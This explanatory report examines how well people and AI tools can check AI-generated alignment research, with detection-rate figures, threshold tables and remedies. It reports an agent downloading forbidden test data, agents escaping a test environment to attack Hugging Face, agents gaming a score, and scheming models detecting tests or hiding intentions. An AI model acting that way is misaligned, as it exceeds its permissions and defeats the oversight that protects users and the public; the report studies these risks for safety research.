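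Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human judges considered 86 of them serious, meaning they could change a result or mislead readers. One invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. The checker had marked 62 of the 86 as serious, so a reviewer who looked only at those would have missed 24 serious mistakes that the checker had found.

To measure how much the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. It caught 60% of them.

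### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to authors before they submitted to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML. PAT divides a paper into sections by theme, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the findings into one report. It examined more than 4,700 submissions.

According to Jayaram and colleagues, 11.6% of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey said PAT had found a significant error in their theoretical results that took over an hour to fix. Among 733 ICML authors, 35.4% said the same, and 31% had run new experiments because of PAT's report. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took changes to seven or eight pages to fix.

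The survey covered fewer than one in five submissions, and authors may have been more likely to answer if PAT had found a significant error in their paper. But assuming each answer concerned a different paper, PAT would have exposed significant errors in about 270 papers, or 6% of all submissions, even if it found none in the papers the survey didn't cover.

Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, yet over 90% in both groups found it mostly or very helpful. Authors can tolerate false alarms because they know their own work well enough to dismiss a mistaken objection quickly. Someone reviewing an AI agent's paper lacks that knowledge, and would be unwise to let the agent decide which objections to ignore.

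Google also tested PAT on 29 real errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. PAT found 89.7% of them, compared with 55.2% for a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tests on real errors are better evidence than tests on planted ones, but the models may have seen some of the corrections during training, and PAT can also search the web.

### Finding errors in an AI agent's work

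There is no known test of an error-finding tool on alignment research itself. Monitors in Anthropic's August study compared agents' papers with their code, but they were part of running the experiment, not tools for human reviewers.

The closest experiment concerned an AI agent's research on how mutations affect proteins. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took a paper generated from the agent's work and planted claims that misrepresented the code or logs. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors. Four received only the paper and the code, and the other four could also question an "audit agent", an AI assistant with access to complete records of the research.

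People with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, and those without it found 0.25, but each group had only four people. The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the audit agent was than an ordinary chatbot.

Another test by Queen and colleagues suggests that the research records help AI auditors identify exaggerated claims in the agent's reports. The auditors scored 0.965 out of 1 with the records and 0.268 without them, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

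The audit agent also found that the research agent had downloaded the test data, although its instructions forbade this. Queen and colleagues found the point where the download happened, restored an earlier version of the project and continued with stricter controls.

### What a tool could do for the threshold

Suppose a tool catches 71% of wrong results, as the best system did with the psychology errors, and a human reviewer independently catches the baseline 30%. The combined detection rate is

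s = 1 − 0.29 × 0.7 ≈ 0.80

and the usefulness threshold becomes

p* = (0.203 × 10 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.203 × 10) ≈ 0.73

compared with 0.90 for the reviewer alone. If false alarms led the reviewer to reject 30% of correct results, the threshold would be 0.78. The table adds other cases. The detection rates for the 71% tool, the pooled systems and the OSVerify filter come from psychology and mathematics, and the remaining inputs are assumptions.

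| Checking | s | r | c | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone (baseline) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Human and tool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| The same, but false alarms lead to more rejections | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| The same, but checking the alarms takes as long as a review | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| The same, but the human finds only errors that the tool also finds | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
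| OSVerify filter at its research-level rates, then a human | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Human and all of Litvak's systems, with every comment checked | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Human and a tool that catches only 35% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.85 |

Pooling all the systems would be worse than using none if a person had to check every comment. They made about 364 comments per paper, counting duplicates, and checking them at five minutes each would add 30 hours to a four-hour review. If software could remove the duplicates and false alarms without losing any real errors, the checking burden could fall back to about 0.1 and the threshold to 0.42. No one has demonstrated that yet, but the possible reduction is a good reason to develop validators like the one in OSVerify.

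The 71% may be too optimistic for alignment research. A planted error is usually a local change to a finished paper, and Litvak does not know how closely his planted errors resemble natural ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated alignment research to be harder to identify than those in human work. The agent may also have failed to run a necessary experiment, such as a test on a model that can recognise when researchers are watching it. If a tool caught these faults only half as often as it caught planted psychology errors, the threshold would be 0.85.

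## Errors that more checking would still miss

Reviewers, reruns and error-finding tools mostly check one result at a time. Before releasing a new AI system, a developer has to combine many results into an overall safety assessment, which can be wrong even if every result in it is sound.

Such errors are central to Bowkis and colleagues' case against relying on automated alignment research. They argue that even if AI agents are not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal) and do not sabotage the work, the agents could still produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

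A developer might use each generation of agents, together with human researchers, to assess the next one. If the assessment is good enough, the developer would release the new model and use it to help assess its successor. At first, people would choose the research questions and write the assessment themselves. Later, the agents would invent the measures and write the assessments, and people would judge the results much as a funding body judges the projects it has paid for. A wrong verdict on one model could therefore affect the research on every later one.

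### Mistakes that reviewers are unlikely to notice

Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent produces 100 results. Ten contain a mistake that reviewers catch 60% of the time, and another ten contain a mistake that they never catch. Reviewers find 6 of the 20 mistakes, a detection rate of 30%.

Now suppose training removes eight of the ten visible mistakes. The agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but reviewers find only about one of the 12 remaining mistakes, and the detection rate falls to 10%. With the other inputs at their assumed baselines, the usefulness threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Counting only the mistakes that reviewers found would overstate the agent's improvement, showing a fall of 80% when the true number fell by 40%.

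AI agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the filename, it can detect the test, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it would not scheme elsewhere. A reviewer could fix the filename in seconds but might never think to check it. Other clues would be harder to find. Models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle features of its style, so a model might recognise a test from its wording alone.

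A flawed measure does more damage than a flawed result. In Anthropic's April study, people designed the score that the agents tried to raise. Once agents design such scores themselves, an unnoticed flaw in a score will affect all later work that tries to raise it.

Some of the agents' reasoning may be impossible for people to understand. A method for aligning a system far more capable than its makers might depend on concepts that people do not have, or on patterns an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. This is a prediction about future systems; the researchers in the April study could follow even the strangest methods. If it comes true, more time or training may not help reviewers.

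The volume of research adds to these problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who gained time by using AI spent over a quarter of that time checking the AI's work. A safety assessment also requires checking how the results depend on each other, and that work grows much faster than the number of papers. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Checking every pair could still miss dependencies that only appear when three or more papers are considered together.

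### Why alignment cannot count on later corrections

Science often recovers from bad judgement. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they lacked evidence for it. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Physicists had been wrong for decades without serious harm.

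If a safety assessment is wrong, the developer would discover the mistake by releasing the model, and a capable scheming model could do catastrophic harm before anyone traced and corrected the mistake. Testing a method on weaker models is safer, but a method that works on them may fail on a stronger one.

Developers do learn from some failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent investigators could study the attack afterwards, but they would not have that chance if a model hid its intentions until it could do irreversible harm. The objection by Bowkis and colleagues is therefore much stronger for very capable models than for today's, and nobody knows at what point learning from failure becomes too dangerous.

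### Ten papers that share one assumption

Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that a new model is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that all ten might depend on the "persona selection model", a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. They give no numbers, so the numbers below are assumptions.

The developer starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. Each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are

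(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

and the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false. In that case the papers show nothing, because they would look just as reassuring if the model were scheming. Imagine 2,000 models, half of them scheming, and assume for simplicity that a safe model always gets reassuring papers:

- All 1,000 safe models get ten reassuring papers.
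- For 200 of the scheming models, the assumption is false, so they get ten reassuring papers too.
- For the other 800 scheming models, the assumption holds, and only about one of them (800/1,024) gets ten reassuring papers.

About 1,201 models have ten reassuring papers, and 201 of those are scheming. A model with ten reassuring papers therefore has about a 17% chance of scheming, roughly 170 times what the developer would calculate by treating the papers as independent.

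Ten reassuring results in a row are more likely when the tests cannot detect scheming, so the developer should trust the assumption less after seeing them. In the example, the chance that it is false rises from 20% to 33%. Taking 20% of the original 50% gives 10%, which is too low because it ignores this rise.

Another 90 papers that relied on the same assumption would leave the risk at 17%. One paper that also halved the odds, but did not rely on the assumption, would cut the risk to 9%. The developer could also test the assumption itself. If the chance that it was false had been 5%, the original ten papers would have left a risk of about 5%.

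Perfect review of each paper would not change the 17%. Every paper could be right about what follows if the assumption holds, and the mistake would come from combining their results as if they were independent. A shared map of the research, like the one Celik and Al-Hashimi propose, could help with assumptions that people know about, but it would not include the ones nobody has noticed.

Dependence between papers can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

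### Nine judges worth two

A developer might ask several AI judges to assess the evidence and feel reassured when they agree. The value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ (rho), the average of n judges has a variance of

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

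m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nine judges provide about as much information as two independent judges if the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.44, and as much as nine if ρ is 0. Adding judges brings m, the equivalent number of independent judges, closer to 1/ρ but never beyond it, so even a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.44 would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine AI models from seven companies were. In the main test, the models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In another test, where the models chose the better of two answers, the correlation was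 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

The panel's majority answer in the main test was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

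Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Among the more sophisticated methods of combining votes, the more reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Using models from several companies did not solve the problem either, since the most strongly correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google.

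*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker but still substantial effect. Ten models that anyone can download had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different models helped a little, since two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

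People's judgments seem to be less alike. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. But the comparison treated the answer most people gave as correct, so it cannot measure mistakes that most people made, which are the main danger in hard-to-supervise tasks.

Kohli tested only questions with fixed answers and notes that the correlation may differ for open-ended work such as reviewing code. Still, the strong overlap between AI reviewers of scientific papers suggests that the problem extends beyond short questions.

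The formula also gives a rough estimate of how far a panel could lower the usefulness threshold. Suppose one human and nine AI reviewers each catch 30% of wrong results. If all ten were independent, they would together catch 97%, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.32. If the nine AI reviewers were equivalent to only two independent ones, the group would catch 66%, lowering the threshold only to 0.82. The 30% is an assumption, and the formula strictly applies to averaged votes, not to the chance that at least one reviewer spots an error.

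### Reasons for more optimism

Carlsmith bases his hopes for automating experimental alignment research on people's record in what he calls normal science, such as biology and physics. In these fields, people have been fairly good at judging whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes.

AI agents that did this kind of work could also run many experiments on the checking methods. For example, they could study whether an AI trained on tasks people can check also does well on tasks that are harder to check. Carlsmith adds that the same difficulty holds back automation in other fields, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve it. He finds this only somewhat reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and the solutions may come too late for alignment.

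Normal science corrects errors better in some fields than in others, though. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, with psychology, where correction works less well. Many alignment experiments are easy to repeat, which should put them closer to physics. But repeating an experiment on a small model does not establish how far the result applies to a much more capable one. The disagreement with Carlsmith is largely about how much of a safety assessment depends on extrapolating from one to the other.

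Leike's case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* starts from Anthropic's recent models, which the company tests with automated audits like those Petri runs. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Fairly simple changes to training reduced one serious type of misbehaviour in AI agents to almost zero.

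Leike also argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. It can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. The AI may have poor research taste, or sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike thinks developers could make up for this by letting it try many ideas, picking out the interesting findings and having it replicate them many times.

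A commenter on his post objects that nobody can separate such judgements from the rest of the work. An agent makes dozens of them while writing code, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and there are too many for anyone to double-check. The commenter adds that human science is self-correcting because different groups make different mistakes. A field that relies on one model, or on a few similar ones, loses that protection.

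Leike agrees that shared errors are a worry, but thinks most of the small judgements matter little. He also expects people to go on evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions. This would work for errors that people recognise when they see them, but not for the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Replication by the same model is similarly limited, because it guards against chance results but repeats the model's own blind spots.

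Later evidence also complicates one of Leike's arguments. He cited "performance gap recovered", the score from Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, as an example of measurable progress in alignment research. Three months later, Anthropic reported that its agents had found several unforeseen ways to raise that score without solving the intended problem.

Others doubt that the improvement in models' alignment is enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. That would still be a large risk, and reaching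 it depends on an effort that governments and companies may not make. Leike also warns that being solvable does not mean the problem has been solved.

### Possible remedies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could improve human judgement by selecting judges carefully, perhaps by testing them on problems with known answers, and by requiring agents to point out the most important decisions in their work. Medical trials of training for reviewers have found small effects, but Bowkis and colleagues cite no trial of selecting people to judge alignment research.

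Judges could also deliberate in a structured way. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. This limits the influence of senior or confident people and brings disagreements into the open. But experts who all share an assumption may agree from the first round and never discuss the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect better judges and better deliberation to help, though probably not enough.

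A hard judgement can sometimes be split into easier ones. A reviewer who cannot say whether a new model is safe might be able to say how relevant one experiment on a small model is to that question. The smaller question still requires judgement, and experts may disagree about it, but splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

The results for each part then have to be combined. Nie and colleagues tested a form of splitting on mathematical proofs, where this is simple because one serious error in any part invalidates the proof. It is harder for a safety assessment, whose parts are probabilities that depend on each other, as in the ten-paper example. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods do not handle this dependence well. They mention Bayesian belief networks as a possible starting point. These diagrams record how the probability of one claim depends on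 others, but they can include only the dependences someone already knows about.

The most unusual remedy is to condense a body of research into a few new papers. One agent would write these papers, and another would read only them and try to predict the conclusions of the original work. More accurate predictions would result in a higher score. People could then read ten papers instead of a thousand and would have far fewer dependencies to consider.

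Condensing the papers would make the evidence easier to read, but the score measures how faithful the new papers are to the old ones, not whether either is true. If all the original papers rely on a false assumption, a perfect summary will too. A person might find that assumption more easily in ten papers than in a thousand, but the method does not guarantee this. Bowkis and colleagues list condensing as future research and report no test of it.

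Another possible approach is to train agents on easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. But someone would have to judge the new experiment to find out whether the skill had carried over, and judging such work was the original difficulty.

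The most direct evidence so far is discouraging. Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and he does not know why. His best guess is that the tasks they had known answers for do not benefit from careful reasoning, so the experiments may have been a poor test of the methods.

Bowkis and colleagues propose fairer tests. Researchers could choose tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and see whether a remedy brings the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. The hidden error could be a false assumption that every paper shares. Trials that plant errors in single papers cannot test whether reviewers would catch that kind of error.

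### Which tasks the checks can reach

Better checking helps most when someone can demonstrate that a result is wrong. A rerun can reveal that a reported number came from the wrong experiment, a reviewer can find a bug in the scoring code, and a held-out test can show that a training method fails on new material. Specialists can also check some fuzzy questions, such as whether a conclusion is too broad or an important comparison is missing.

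*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's August study, similarly limits its claims to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warns that its results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research. It also leaves open whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers could test that with another experiment, but they have no comparable way to determine whether evidence from weak models applies to a model too dangerous to test, or whether a large body of evidence rests on a shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

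The table shows how such blind spots limit the usefulness threshold. In it, checking catches every error that people or tools can see and no others, and r and c are at their baselines. The last two columns use a loss of 10 for an ordinary wrong result and 100 for a false claim that a system is safe. These conditions and values are all assumptions.

| Share of wrong results with an error that nobody can see | Best possible s | Threshold p* if L = 10 | Threshold p* if L = 100 |
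|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Better checking could greatly lower the threshold for an ordinary training method, even if it still missed a quarter of the errors. For a claim that a system is safe, the threshold would stay at 0.93 if checking could not detect the errors in just a tenth of the wrong results, however well people checked everything else.
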